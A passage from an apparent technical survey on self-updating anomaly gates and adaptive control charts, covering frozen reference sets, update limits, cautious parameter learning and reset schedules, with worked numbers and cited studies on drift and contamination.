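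WARDEN then turns the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for ordinary inputs. It uses

$$e=a\,p^{\,a-1}\quad\text{with } a=0.1.$$

The average e-value is at most 1 because the integral of $a\,p^{a-1}$ from 0 to 1 is 1. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 6.3, and the smallest possible p-value gives about 72. Unlike p-values, e-values allow a simple rule for a whole batch even when its inputs depend on one another.

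That rule, called e-BH, sorts the e-values in the batch and finds the largest number $k$ for which the $k$-th highest is at least

$$\frac{64}{\delta k}=\frac{640}{k},$$

where $\delta=0.1$ is the permitted average share of wrong entries per batch. WARDEN admits those $k$ inputs, or none if no $k$ qualifies. Suppose 12 inputs are more foreign than the entire reserve. Each has an e-value of 72, the requirement for 12 is 53, and all 12 enter the dictionary. If there are only five such inputs and nothing else stands out, the requirement is 128 and none enters. With these settings, WARDEN can never admit fewer than nine inputs at once. In a steady stream with 1 per cent outliers, nine in a batch of 64 would almost never occur, so the dictionary would stay nearly empty.

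#### The bound and the measurements

Since a cap on the error share per batch can't keep a bank clean by itself, WARDEN's guarantee comes from a fixed minimum of evidence for every admission. Even if all 64 inputs qualify, each needs an e-value of at least 10, which means a p-value below 0.006. An ordinary input reaches that with a probability of about 0.6 per cent, or at most 0.96 per cent after allowing, with 95 per cent confidence, for an unlucky reserve. The expected number of wrong admissions is therefore at most

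$$64\times0.0096\approx0.62\text{ per batch}.$$

This number doesn't depend on the dictionary's impurity, so past errors can't make new ones more likely. It also holds if an adversary who knows the reserve chooses every outlier, because a wrong entry is by definition an ordinary input, and the adversary doesn't control ordinary inputs.

The bound on impurity is 0.62 divided by the average number of admissions per batch. It is 0.06 at ten admissions per batch but 0.62 at one, which guarantees little. Measured impurity was far below 0.62. In 4,800 runs with standard settings, it never exceeded 0.111, the value that one wrong entry among nine would give. Without this test, the dictionary's impurity exceeded 0.9. In a repeat with new random seeds, only six runs exceeded 0.111, and their dictionaries held fewer than ten entries. Among about 400,000 admissions, an average of 0.2 per cent were wrong,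 and errors were almost unrelated to how impure the dictionary already was.

These results are strong evidence that frozen admission breaks the feedback loop, but the tests favored WARDEN in one respect. The reserve came from the same test data as the ordinary inputs. A deployed system might have only older training data, and using such data nearly doubled false alarms in Balachandran's other tests. A stale reserve would also raise the limit on wrong admissions.

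The dictionary contributed almost nothing to detection. WARDEN ranks inputs with its frozen score, so its AUROC equals that of a frozen detector by design. It allots half its false-alarm allowance to the dictionary, and it detected a median of 11 percentage points fewer outliers than a detector that allotted the whole allowance to the frozen score. As Balachandran made outliers more similar to reserve examples, false alarms did not rise and impurity fell to zero, but the share of outliers detected dropped from 62 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

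### From outliers to accepted inputs

WARDEN's guarantee does not apply to a gate that stores the inputs it accepts. The wrong entries in an outlier dictionary are ordinary inputs, and the reserve shows how ordinary inputs score. But when a gate stores accepted inputs, its wrong entries are outliers, and the reserve does not show how often outliers will score like ordinary data. The proof makes no assumption about outliers either.

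Reversing the test doesn't help. A gate that stored every input with a p-value above 0.006 would keep about 99.4 per cent of ordinary inputs, but it would also keep every outlier that falls within the ordinary range. A high p-value means only that the test found no evidence against an input being ordinary.

A reserve of known outliers would provide the missing comparison. The gate could store an input only if it looked more ordinary than nearly all of them, and by the same argument, this rule would limit wrong admissions. But the limit would apply only to the kinds of outliers in the reserve, and engineers often install a gate to catch kinds that nobody has seen before.

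Removing the feedback is still useful. Suppose foreign inputs make up a share $u$ of arrivals, a frozen gate accepts a fraction $\beta$ of them, and it rejects a fraction $A$ of ordinary inputs. If that gate alone decides what to store, the bank's impurity settles at

$$\frac{u\beta}{u\beta+(1-u)(1-A)}.$$

With a frozen reference set, no term depends on the bank, so errors don't multiply. The example gate jumped to 99 per cent impurity when foreign inputs with mean 5 reached 75 per cent of traffic. A frozen gate accepts 2.3 per cent of those inputs, and impurity stays at 6.4 per cent. If the foreign inputs have mean 2 instead, the frozen gate accepts 84 per cent of them. When they make up a tenth of arrivals, impurity is then 8.6 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent it would be with no gate.

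The live centre also can't pass 3, which is one radius, because every stored input lies between −3 and 3. In a mixed stream the centre settles at about $3v$, because the borderline inputs no longer move outwards with the live edge.

### What the anchors cost

An anchor that limits creep also limits how far the gate can follow legitimate drift. The table compares the designs on the example gate. The last column assumes that the mean of the ordinary data moves to 2 and stays there, with no foreign inputs, and that the live centre has settled.

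| Design | Centre after an endless borderline run | Centre at a 10% borderline share | False-alarm rate after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | no limit | 0.35 | 0.3% |
| Outer boundary at 4 | 4 | 0.35 | 2.4% |
| Frozen share of 50% | 3 | 0.16 | 2.4% |
| Frozen share of 80% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 8.6% |
| Frozen share of 90% | 0.33 | 0.03 | 12% |
| Frozen test for storage, live gate for decisions | 3 | 0.30 | 0.4% |
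| Entire gate frozen | 0 | 0 | 16% |

Using a frozen test only for storage does surprisingly well here. The stored inputs are cut off at 3, but their average is still 1.7, so the live region moves most of the way to the new data. The false-alarm rate rises as the drift grows, from 7 per cent at a mean of 4 to about 61 per cent at a mean of 6. A modest share of borderline inputs also moves the centre further than it would with a permanent frozen share. The choice between the two methods depends on how much drift the engineer expects, which they can't determine from the stream alone.

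#### Gaps and contamination in the original sample

A frozen set can only represent the data available when someone collected it. A random sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up one in a thousand ordinary inputs. Even if the group appears once or twice, a gate that requires ten close neighbours will keep rejecting it. A sample from January to March can miss summer entirely. An unanchored gate might gradually learn to accept such inputs, but an outer boundary that excludes them will do so permanently.

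Qiao and colleagues study the same problem in hospitals and banks, where each institution holds a narrow slice of the data and can't share it. Samples that look good against one institution's data can crowd out groups found only in others. The researchers propose building a joint reference without exchanging raw records, and this reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments. An engineer with several sites could similarly check a frozen set for missing groups before deployment.

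Freezing the reference set also makes any initial contamination permanent. If 2 per cent of the frozen points lie at 5 and the rest average 0, the overall mean is only 0.1 too high, which barely affects an averaging gate. But a nearest-neighbour gate that accepts anything within 0.3 of a stored point will accept inputs from 4.7 to 5.3 as long as even one frozen point lies at 5. A live memory would eventually drop that point.

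In WARDEN, contamination of the reserve makes the gate too strict. One extreme outlier among the 1,500 examples raises the smallest group of new inputs the gate can admit from nine to seventeen, unless those inputs are more extreme than the outlier. Eight such outliers, about half a per cent of the reserve, keep out every less extreme input, so the dictionary stays clean but may also stay empty.

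#### Who may revise the set

Legitimate drift or a newly discovered gap will eventually make the frozen set wrong, and someone will have to change it. The process that updates the live memory should not have permission to make that change. If it did, the frozen set would adapt too, only more slowly.

Revising the reference set requires data that the gate didn't select. If new examples come from accepted inputs, the set keeps its old blind spots, and inputs the gate wrongly accepted can become a permanent part of it. A random sample of all incoming inputs, labelled without using the gate's score, avoids both problems. For generative models, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly recommends keeping a core of human data in every round and, where several models train one another, leaving one human-trained model fixed.

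Each revision is a refit, so a long series of small, reasonable revisions can add up to drift. The reviewers can limit this by testing a proposed set against all earlier versions, as Feng, Emerson and Simon did with medical software, and by recording who approved each example and on what evidence. If the ordinary data really have changed, the new set will fail some of the old tests, and the reviewers will have to decide which of those tests no longer apply.

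A new encoder also requires a new version of the reference set. The engineer has to run the raw examples through the new encoder, recompute the threshold from their new scores, and deploy the encoder, embeddings and threshold together. Until then, the gate has to keep using the old encoder.

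## Limits on how fast the reference may change

Frozen data limit how far a gate can eventually move. Engineers can also limit how fast it moves, so that someone has time to notice a change before it grows large. They can cap the size of each update, the total change since the last review, and the influence of any one source, and they can restrict which admitted inputs enter the reference set.

### Steps, budgets and reviews

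Suppose the example gate may move its centre by at most 0.01 radii, or 0.03 units, a day, however many inputs it admits. Without this limit, 1,000 borderline inputs in a row would move the centre by a full radius, and a busy gate could receive that many in ten minutes. With the limit, the same shift takes at least 100 days. The limit works very well against short disturbances, such as the quiet night that moved the centre to 5.2, which would move it by only 0.03 units under the limit.

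A step limit doesn't stop a steady push, though. In the worst case, the gate accepts an input at 3.5 after 17 days, and after 200 days it rejects everything it accepted at the start. *A New Protocol* (Giot, 2013) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which a series of small changes raised the equal error rates of typing-based logins from 9.9–18.9 per cent to 19.1–63.6 per cent. The equal error rate is the rate at which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common.

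The engineer therefore also needs a cumulative budget, a maximum displacement from the last approved position. A gate that has used up its budget still classifies inputs, but it stops refitting until the next review. The budget should count net displacement, not the total length of the steps. A thousand ordinary inputs move the example centre back and forth by about 0.8 units in total, but it typically ends up within a few hundredths of a unit of where it started.

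Like a step limit, a budget that renews, such as 0.1 radii in any 30 days, does not cap the total change. Ten approved moves of 0.1 radii can add up to a full radius, so reviewers should also compare the gate with all its earlier approved versions, as Feng and colleagues did with medical software.

Let $g$ be the fastest legitimate drift the engineer expects, $s$ the step limit, $D_{\max}$ the budget and $T$ the time between reviews. The limit should satisfy

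$$g < s \le \frac{D_{\max}}{T}.$$

If $s$ is below $g$, the gate falls behind the data. If $s$ is above $D_{\max}/T$, the gate can use up its budget before the next review. Suppose the ordinary mean drifts by 0.002 standard deviations a day, or about 0.0007 radii, and the budget is 0.1 radii. With a review every 30 days, any limit between 0.0007 and 0.0033 radii a day works. With a review every 180 days, the upper end falls to 0.0006, which is below the drift rate, so no limit works. The engineer then has to schedule more frequent reviews or allow a larger budget.

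The expected drift varies a lot between applications. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) found measurable drift in people's typing within the first weeks, which kept growing over the eight-week study. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) measured a drift of about 2.3 bits per decade (less than 2 per cent) in 128-bit codes computed from faces, and suggests that re-enrolling people every five to ten years is enough. A step limit suited to typing would therefore be far too loose for faces.

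Legitimate changes can also be sudden. The typing study lists hardware changes as a cause of drift, and a new keyboard can alter someone's typing overnight. If the ordinary mean in the example jumps by 1, a gate limited to 0.002 radii a day needs 167 days to follow, and the budget would stop it well before then. The gate would reject about 2 per cent of ordinary inputs until someone confirmed the change and moved the centre by hand.

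Limiting how far the centre moves is not always enough, because refitting can shrink or grow the radius while the centre stays put, and a nearest-neighbour gate may have no meaningful centre. In either case, an engineer can limit how often the live gate and the last approved version disagree on a fixed set of test inputs.

### Limits on one source

A single faulty sensor can send thousands of borderline inputs while all the others work normally. To keep it from dominating the reference set, the engineer can give each source at most a share $q$ of the memory. Once a source has filled its places, each new input from it replaces one of its own old ones. If everything stored from that source lies at the edge, the displacement is at most about

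$$D=\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is the earlier ceiling with $q$ as the borderline share.

If 50 sensors each have 20 of the example gate's 1,000 places, $q$ is 2 per cent, and one faulty sensor can move the centre by only about 0.06. Seven faulty sensors must all push in the same direction before the gate permanently accepts an input at 3.5.

Reserved places also make a runaway much less likely. Without this limit, the example gate never settled when 34 per cent of arrivals were borderline. With it, if 17 of the 50 sensors are faulty, they hold 34 per cent of the memory, but the working sensors keep their places even when the gate rejects their new inputs. The centre still shifts a long way, but it settles at about 1.75.

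This protection depends on knowing where each input came from, which is hard on an open website. It also makes the gate slow to accept a source whose ordinary data differ from the others', such as a sensor in an unusually cold room. Limiting each source's share does little to protect a nearest-neighbour gate. That gate can instead require an input's nearest neighbours to come from several sources, so that no source can build a chain alone.

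### A stricter threshold for updating

Many biometric systems apply a stricter test for learning from an input than for accepting it. Marcialis, Didaci and colleagues (2012) describe "self-update" systems, which add a new sample to a user's stored gallery only if its match score exceeds a separate updating threshold. The slides *Template Update Evaluation* describe a typing-based login that also uses two thresholds. According to *A Survey of Keystroke Dynamics Biometrics*, some systems first let the stored set grow to a chosen length and then replace old samples, adding new ones only if they don't differ significantly from the current model.

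Suppose the example gate accepts inputs within 3 of its centre but refits only on those within an inner radius $\rho$. The largest step is then $\rho/n$ instead of $3/n$. In an unbroken run of inputs at the inner edge, the displacement after $i$ inputs is

$$D_i=\frac{\rho}{3}\cdot\frac{i}{n}.$$

An inner radius of 1.5 halves the speed, but the displacement still has no upper limit.

The stricter threshold can even make things worse when ordinary inputs are mixed in. The table assumes the borderline inputs always lie at the edge of the inner region, which is the worst case for each design.

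| Inner radius | Inputs in a row to move the centre one radius | Resting centre at a 10% share | Share above which the centre runs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no separate threshold) | 1,000 | 0.35 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.31 | 25.5% |
| 1.5 | 2,000 | 0.36 | 19.7% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.67 | 11.8% |

The inner threshold weakens each push, but it also discards the ordinary inputs furthest behind the centre, which pull the centre back hardest. At an inner radius of 1.5, the two effects nearly cancel for small displacements. At larger displacements, the lost pull matters more, and the gate runs away at a lower share than it would without the inner threshold.

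The threshold works much better against foreign inputs that don't follow the edge. When foreign inputs had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the example gate jumped to them once they made up about 74 per cent of traffic. With an inner radius of 1.5, they would have to exceed 99 per cent for the gate to jump, because hardly any of them fall close enough to the centre. The threshold therefore helps less when foreign inputs can adapt to the gate or happen to lie at its inner edge.

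The stored data also lose their tails, so the radius will shrink unless the engineer fixes it or estimates it from other data. Legitimate drift becomes harder to follow too. If the ordinary mean jumps to 4, a gate with an inner threshold of 1.5 can learn from only 0.6 per cent of ordinary inputs, compared with 16 per cent without it.

### Charts that learn while they monitor

Factories have a similar problem with control charts, which raise an alarm when a measurement falls outside limits on either side of the process mean. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, works like the example gate. With limits at three standard deviations, it raises a false alarm about once in 370 measurements, a figure called the average run length. Two other kinds, CUSUM and EWMA charts, combine successive measurements, which helps them detect small, lasting shifts.

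A self-starting chart compares each measurement with the mean and standard deviation of all the earlier ones, then updates both to include it. It doesn't need a separate sample of ordinary data, so it suits short production runs. Colosimo (2026), in *Self-Starting Control Charts for Few-Shot In Situ Monitoring in Customized Manufacturing*, proposes the approach for additive manufacturing, where small, customised batches leave little historical data.

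The weakness of these charts is what Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, calls "shift absorption". If the process shifts by $\delta$ after $m$ ordinary measurements and the chart misses it, the running mean follows the shift, as the centre of a full-memory gate does. After $j$ more measurements, the shift appears to be only

$$\delta\,\frac{m}{m+j}.$$

In one of Bourazas's examples, ten ordinary measurements come before twenty that have shifted by one standard deviation. After all thirty, the shift looks about a third of its true size. If 1,000 ordinary measurements had come first, it would look 98 per cent of its true size.

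Bourazas therefore advises operators to investigate the first alarm quickly, because the chart may return to normal while the process is still faulty. Capizzi and Zago (2022), in *Implementation of self-starting monitoring schemes based on online parameter learning*, add that the chance of missing this "window of opportunity" is greatest when the shift is small or comes early.

Bourazas also recommends an informative prior, which is an initial estimate of the mean with a stated uncertainty. If single measurements have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the prior has standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the prior counts as $\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$ extra measurements. With $\sigma=1$ and $\sigma_0=0.1$, it counts as 100 measurements that never change. These slow absorption most at the start, when the chart is most vulnerable, but a long stream of new measurements eventually outweighs them.

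In *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019) simulated charts that started with 200 samples of five measurements each and updated their limits after each accepted sample, for 1,800 more samples. Occasionally the mean shifted by half a standard deviation and stayed there until the chart raised an alarm. If operators couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, the average run length of the Shewhart charts fell from about 370 samples to 208, so false alarms became more frequent. If operators could trace each alarm to its cause and delete everything recorded since the shift began, the average run length stayed at about 370.

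Larger, more frequent shifts of three standard deviations didn't harm the Shewhart charts, which detected almost all of them immediately. EWMA charts reacted more slowly and absorbed many of the shifted samples. Their average run length fell to 44 without tracing. The harm thus depends on how long a chart takes to detect a shift, and a large shift can do more damage than a small one if the chart is slow.

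### Waiting before an update

Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, proposed holding new measurements back until the process appears stable. Let $d$ be the number of measurements since the last update, and let $\bar x_{i-d}$ and $s_{i-d}$ be the mean and standard deviation calculated at that update. At measurement $i$, the chart updates only if

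$$\sum_{j=i-d+1}^{i}\left(\frac{x_j-\bar x_{i-d}}{s_{i-d}}\right)^2 < Ad-B.$$

They suggest $A=1.5$ and $B=50$. If the estimates are accurate and nothing has changed, each term in the sum averages 1. The sum then grows by 1 per measurement and the right-hand side by 1.5, so the right-hand side overtakes it after about 100 measurements. A shift of $\delta$ standard deviations raises the average term to $1+\delta^2$, and the expected wait becomes

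$$d\approx\frac{B}{A-(1+\delta^2)}.$$

For a shift of half a standard deviation, this gives 200 measurements. For shifts of about 0.71 standard deviations or more, the sum grows at least as fast as the right-hand side, and the chart should rarely update.

*Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (Huberts, Goedhart and Does, 2022) compares this wait with the time to an alarm. A Shewhart chart with an average run length of 500 takes 202 measurements on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. Going by these averages, the chart updates on the shifted data just before it detects the shift. A related simulation used 6,000 charts, each with 50 initial measurements and the average run length set to 370. More than 60 per cent of the charts updated before they raised an alarm.

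The rule is much better at blocking borderline inputs to the example gate than at blocking a small shift in all the data. An input at 3 adds 9 to the sum but only 1.5 to the right-hand side. If the mean and standard deviation used in the test stay at 0 and 1, updates should become rare once borderline inputs exceed about 6.6 per cent of those admitted. At 5 per cent, the gate still updates about every 400 inputs, and each update includes the borderline ones.

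The rule can also block legitimate drift. If all the ordinary data jump by one standard deviation, the rule keeps the gate from following. A slow drift gets through because the test only measures change since the last update. Delayed updating therefore limits sudden change, but the engineer still needs to set a limit on total change across updates.

### When a contaminated update helps

Huberts and colleagues also found that updating on shifted data can improve a chart that started with few measurements. Their example has 50 ordinary measurements and 115 more whose mean has shifted by 0.25 standard deviations. Including the shifted data raises the estimated mean by about 0.17 standard deviations, but it also more than triples the amount of data.

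The extra data help because a chart based on few measurements needs wide limits. With only 50, the estimated mean and standard deviation could be well off, and limits at three estimated standard deviations might cause far too many false alarms. To guarantee a low false-alarm rate with high probability, the limits must be at 3.61 estimated standard deviations with 50 measurements, but only 3.26 with 165. The upper limit therefore falls from about 3.61 to about 3.46, even though the mean used to calculate it is too high, so the chart detects upward shifts sooner than before the update.

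This benefit disappears as the initial sample grows. Huberts and colleagues found that charts with 500 initial measurements generally did best when they updated very slowly or not at all. For shifts of up to one standard deviation, they recommend an EWMA chart that keeps its original estimates. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) also studied how errors in the initial estimates affect a chart's run length, using initial samples of 25, 50 and 100 groups of measurements. It recommends at least 100 groups if the chart must guarantee its false-alarm performance.

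Huberts and colleagues turned their results into rules for choosing $A$ and $B$ from the number of initial measurements, $m$, and the smallest shift the operator cares about, $\delta$. For shifts above one standard deviation, they recommend $A=2$ and $B=50$. For smaller shifts on a Shewhart chart, the rules are

$$A=\max\left(\left\lceil 2-\frac{|\delta|}{2}-\frac{m-50}{250}\right\rceil,\,0\right),\qquad B=(m+50)\,|\delta|,$$

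where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For EWMA and CUSUM charts, $\frac43|\delta|$ replaces $|\delta|/2$ in the formula for $A$, and $B$ doubles.

With 50 initial measurements and $\delta=0.5$, the Shewhart rules give $A=2$ and $B=50$. The expected wait after a shift of that size drops from 200 measurements under the original settings to 67, so the chart absorbs shifted data sooner. This contamination is the tradeoff for better estimates. With the example gate's 1,000 initial points, $A$ is 0 and the gate never updates. Huberts and colleagues warn that the rules may not apply outside the settings they tested.

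They tried the rules on 340 measurements of the torque used to tighten bolts in truck engines. The first 102 were the initial sample, and the torque shifted shortly after measurement 200. With the original settings, the chart never updated, and it raised an alarm at measurement 255. With $A=2$ and $B=30.4$, it updated several times and raised an alarm at about measurement 220. One dataset is weak evidence for the rules, but it shows that waiting too long to update can also delay an alarm.

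The simulations of these charts assume that the true ordinary mean never changes, so the only reason to update is to estimate it more accurately. A self-updating gate that starts with 1,000 vetted points has little accuracy to gain, and its engineer updates it mainly to follow legitimate drift, which the simulations leave out.

### Updating less when a shift looks likely

Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability*, describe the choice between fixed and updated estimates as a trade-off between bias and variance. Later faults can't affect estimates fixed at the start, but these estimates vary a lot if the initial sample was small. Updating after every measurement makes the estimates more precise, but lets an undetected shift bias them. As a compromise, Zago and Capizzi update the estimates less often when the chart shows signs of a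 shift. Once the signs disappear, the estimates take in all the measurements held back in the meantime, so a fault that no longer shows on the chart can still contaminate them.

They compared the three charts on the number of intensive-care patients in New York City in 2020. The initial sample covered 41 days in July and August, with an average of 66 patients, and the count appeared to start rising around 25 September. The cautious chart raised an alarm on 26 September, the constantly updated one on 27 September and the fixed one on 7 October. The fixed chart was slow partly because it needed a wider limit. Updating had a clear advantage in this case, but the one-day difference between the cautious and constantly updated charts is little evidence about the value of caution.

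Simulations in the supplement to Zago and Capizzi's paper provide better evidence. They report that both their rule and Capizzi and Masarotto's did better overall than fixed or constantly updated estimates, though neither rule was best everywhere. Zago and Capizzi's rule worked well on charts that were sensitive to small shifts, where it updated more often and made later estimates more precise. On less sensitive charts, it failed to pause for small shifts and absorbed some of them, while Capizzi and Masarotto's more conservative rule kept them out. A pause that depends on the chart's own signal fails when the chart misses the shift, and a gate whose own score determines when it stops learning has the same weakness.

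More recent work also supports cautious updating. *Cautious parameter learning for a joint mean and variance monitoring CUSUM scheme* (2025) compared ways of updating a chart that monitors both the mean and the spread, with shifts starting at many different times. A conservative updating rule gave the best balance between detection delay and false alarms, even with a small initial sample. Huberts and colleagues recommended faster updates for small samples, but they studied charts for the mean alone and judged them mainly by how quickly they detected shifts. The 2025 result is more relevant to a gate, which often refits its radius as well as its centre.

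Such a chart is still difficult to set up. Wendler, Beruvides and Tercero Gómez (2025), in *Calibration of a joint monitoring scheme with cautious parameter learning*, say the main problem is choosing separate limits for the mean and the variance that together guarantee the intended false-alarm performance. They present one recent solution and call for more research.

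## Periodic and triggered resets

Limits on change slow the gate's drift but don't undo drift that has already happened. A reset undoes it by returning the gate to a saved state, either on a schedule or when some measurement crosses a threshold. Kloft and Laskov's rule, which returns the centre to its starting position when false alarms exceed a limit, is a triggered reset.

### What a reset has to restore

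A reset has to restore all of the gate's parts together. If an engineer restores the example gate's centre but leaves points accepted during the drift in its memory, the next average over those points will move the centre out again. Likewise, a gate with a neural encoder needs its encoder, reference vectors and threshold to come from the same version.

Resetting the gate does not undo what a model has already learned from wrongly admitted inputs. The engineer can undo it by rolling the model's weights back to a version saved before the creep began, but this also discards the model's legitimate learning since then. Alternatively, the engineer can run the logged training inputs through the restored gate and retrain on those that pass. This filtering removes inputs from outside the original region, but not a skewed run of borderline inputs from inside it.

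Restoring the weights alone may not be enough, because training software usually keeps a running record of recent updates, which could push the weights back toward their values before the reset. The full reset in *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) therefore restores this record along with the weights. OriTTA, the method in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), also refills its memory of stored images and clears the thresholds it uses to select inputs.

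Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, introduce ASR, a method that carries some learning across a reset by keeping an average of a classifier's earlier weights and pulling the restored weights towards it. On a stream that cycled 20 times through four kinds of image corruption, this raised accuracy from 41.0 to 41.6 per cent. When they delayed the resets, accuracy fell to as low as 38.1 per cent. With a different base method, it fell from 36.9 to 28.3 per cent, below the 35.9 per cent that method reached with no resets. They attribute these drops to damaged weights that entered the average just before each reset, though a late reset also leaves a damaged classifier in use for longer.

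### The sawtooth

Suppose the gate has a fixed memory length $n$ and returns to its starting state after every $T$ admitted inputs. A borderline input moves the centre by at most $1/n$ of a radius, so

$$D \le \frac{T}{n}$$

however long the stream runs. In the worst case the displacement climbs steadily, drops to zero and climbs again, like the teeth of a saw. With $T=500$, the example gate's centre can get half a radius out, to 1.5, and the gate then briefly accepts inputs up to 4.5. Keeping out an input at 3.5 permanently requires a reset at least every 166 admissions.

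The other memory rules also have ceilings. For $T=500$, the ceiling is 0.65 radii if the gate drops its oldest point and 0.41 radii if it keeps every point between resets.

The engineer should schedule resets by the number of inputs admitted rather than by the hour. The gate received 4,800 inputs during the quiet night when its centre drifted to 5.2. A daily reset at dusk would not have reduced that drift, but resetting every 500 admissions would have kept the centre within about 0.7.

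Resets can also stop runaway drift that ordinary inputs can't correct. After that night, the gate's centre kept moving away from 0, although only 5 per cent of daytime inputs were borderline. If the gate is reset once at dawn, its centre returns to 0 and then stays near 0.16 under the same daytime traffic.

A nearest-neighbour gate benefits much less from the same schedule. Each accepted input can extend a chain by the full distance $e$, so with $e=0.3$, 500 admissions could move the edge 150 units. To stop the chain before it reaches an input at 9, the gate would have to reset before every twentieth admission.

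How much resets reduce impurity depends on where the errors come from. Without resets, a bank of 1,000 entries with a 2 per cent error rate when clean and a feedback strength of 0.9 settles at 20 per cent impurity. Resetting it every 500 admissions keeps its average impurity at or below about 1 per cent. Resets don't help much if even a clean bank admits mostly wrong entries. In Balachandran's bursty streams with 1 per cent outliers, the outlier dictionary was typically at least 90 per cent wrong within a few batches, so a reset every hundred batches would leave it mostly wrong nearly all the time.

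### Which state to restore

The ceiling exists only because every reset returns to the same point. Suppose the gate instead goes back to a checkpoint saved $s$ admissions earlier, with $s$ smaller than $T$. Each cycle then keeps a displacement of $(T-s)/n$, and after $i$ admissions the total is about

$$D_i \approx \left(1-\frac{s}{T}\right)\frac{i}{n}.$$

If the gate resets every 500 admissions to its state from 100 admissions earlier, its centre drifts a net 0.4 radii per cycle. The drift reaches two radii after 2,500 admissions, compared with 2,000 without resets.

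A safe checkpoint has to be older than the longest plausible delay in detecting a fault. If a burst of borderline inputs ends 300 admissions before the alarm, any checkpoint less than 300 admissions old contains the whole burst. Recent checkpoints preserve recent adaptation, but they work only if someone finds the fault quickly. For slow creep, the detection delay may have no limit. If a checkpoint isn't known to be old enough, someone has to vet it before the gate returns to it.

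An experiment on classifiers shows that a checkpoint that moves very slowly has the same weakness. Many classifiers that adapt during use learn from a "teacher", a second copy of the model whose weights are an exponential average of the adapting model's weights. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that the original model's share of that average fades towards zero. With the usual memory of 1,000 updates, the share is below 1 per cent after 5,000 updates.

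One experiment compared a teacher that keeps changing with a frozen one, using a simple training objective on a standard sequence of corrupted photographs. After one pass, the changing teacher's accuracy was 35.5 per cent and the frozen teacher's was 35.4. Over 20 passes, the changing teacher's average accuracy fell to 22.1 per cent, while the frozen teacher's was 36.9. Slowing the changing teacher's updates tenfold delayed the decline. In a test with CoTTA, a well-known adaptation method, the slower teacher was ahead of the frozen one over 20 passes but far behind it over 100.

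### What a reset costs

A reset removes legitimate adaptation along with creep. The restored example gate rejects 6.7 per cent of ordinary inputs if their mean has moved to 1.5, and half of them if it has moved to 3. The gate then has to adapt to the change again using the inputs it admits. After a move to 3, it needs about 2,000 arrivals to bring its false-alarm rate down to 1 per cent, and a gate that resets every 500 admissions never reaches that rate.

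The table gives the average false-alarm rate over a full cycle, assuming that the mean has moved permanently and no foreign inputs arrive.

| Reset after | Worst-case displacement | False-alarm rate, mean at 1.5 | False-alarm rate, mean at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | no limit | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2,000 admissions | 2 radii | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.5% | 23% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 3.8% | 33% |
| 166 | 0.17 | 5.5% | 43% |
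| Frozen gate | 0 | 6.7% | 50% |

Resetting often enough to limit creep meaningfully also removes most of the benefit of adapting. Periodic resets therefore suit a gate whose ordinary data fluctuate around a stable centre, or change briefly and return, but they are a poor choice if the data have changed permanently.

#### Going only part of the way back

A partial reset moves the centre a fraction $\lambda$ of the way back to its start. The worst-case peak is then the one that a new run of $T$ inputs exactly restores:

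$$D=(1-\lambda)D+\frac{T}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{T}{\lambda n}.$$

Moving the centre halfway back every 500 admissions limits drift to one radius, as does a full reset every 1,000, but the partial reset follows real change better. With the ordinary mean at 3, its false-alarm rate averages about 12 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the full reset. But a long borderline run keeps the centre between 0.5 and 1 radius from its original position, whereas a full reset returns it there each time. Very small, very frequent partial resets have much the same effect as a permanent share of frozen points.

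#### New data and parallel gates

If the ordinary data themselves have moved, the engineer can refit the gate on a newly vetted set instead of the original one. The new set can be small if only the centre needs correcting. In the example, the mean of 100 correctly labelled ordinary inputs, chosen at random from all arrivals, has a standard error of 0.1, which hardly affects the false-alarm rate.

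Running a frozen gate beside the adaptive one avoids the sudden loss after a reset. Reviewers can then decide the cases where the two gates disagree. If the ordinary mean is 1.5 and the adaptive gate is centred there, the gates disagree on about 67 of every 1,000 ordinary inputs, which may be manageable. If the mean is 3, they disagree on half of the ordinary inputs, and the frozen gate needs replacing.

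Sójka and colleagues tested a similar pairing, in which a frozen teacher guides an adapting classifier that makes the final predictions. Across five long streams with batches of 64 images, freezing the teacher raised the average accuracy of four existing methods by 2.4 to 12.2 percentage points. In some cases, freezing the teacher also limited learning. For example, CoTTA's accuracy on 20 passes through the corrupted photographs fell from 52.8 to 35.4 per cent.

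### Resets in adapting classifiers

Most experiments on resets concern image classifiers that retrain on their own predictions. After long use, such a classifier can collapse, assigning nearly every image to a few classes. Press, Schneider and colleagues tested this in *RDumb* (2023) with Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), streams of 7.5 million photographs in which one kind of blur, noise or weather gradually replaces another. They chose the corruptions to keep the difficulty constant, so that a fall in accuracy would come from the retraining.

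RDumb runs an existing adaptation method, ETA, and restores the original weights every 1,000 batches. On the medium streams, accuracy was 17.3 per cent for the unadapted classifier, 1.1 per cent for ETA without resets, and 38.9 per cent for RDumb. Averaged over five benchmarks, RDumb scored 37.9 per cent. The best of the more elaborate methods, which penalises movement away from the original weights, scored 35.5 per cent. Five other methods did worse than not adapting.

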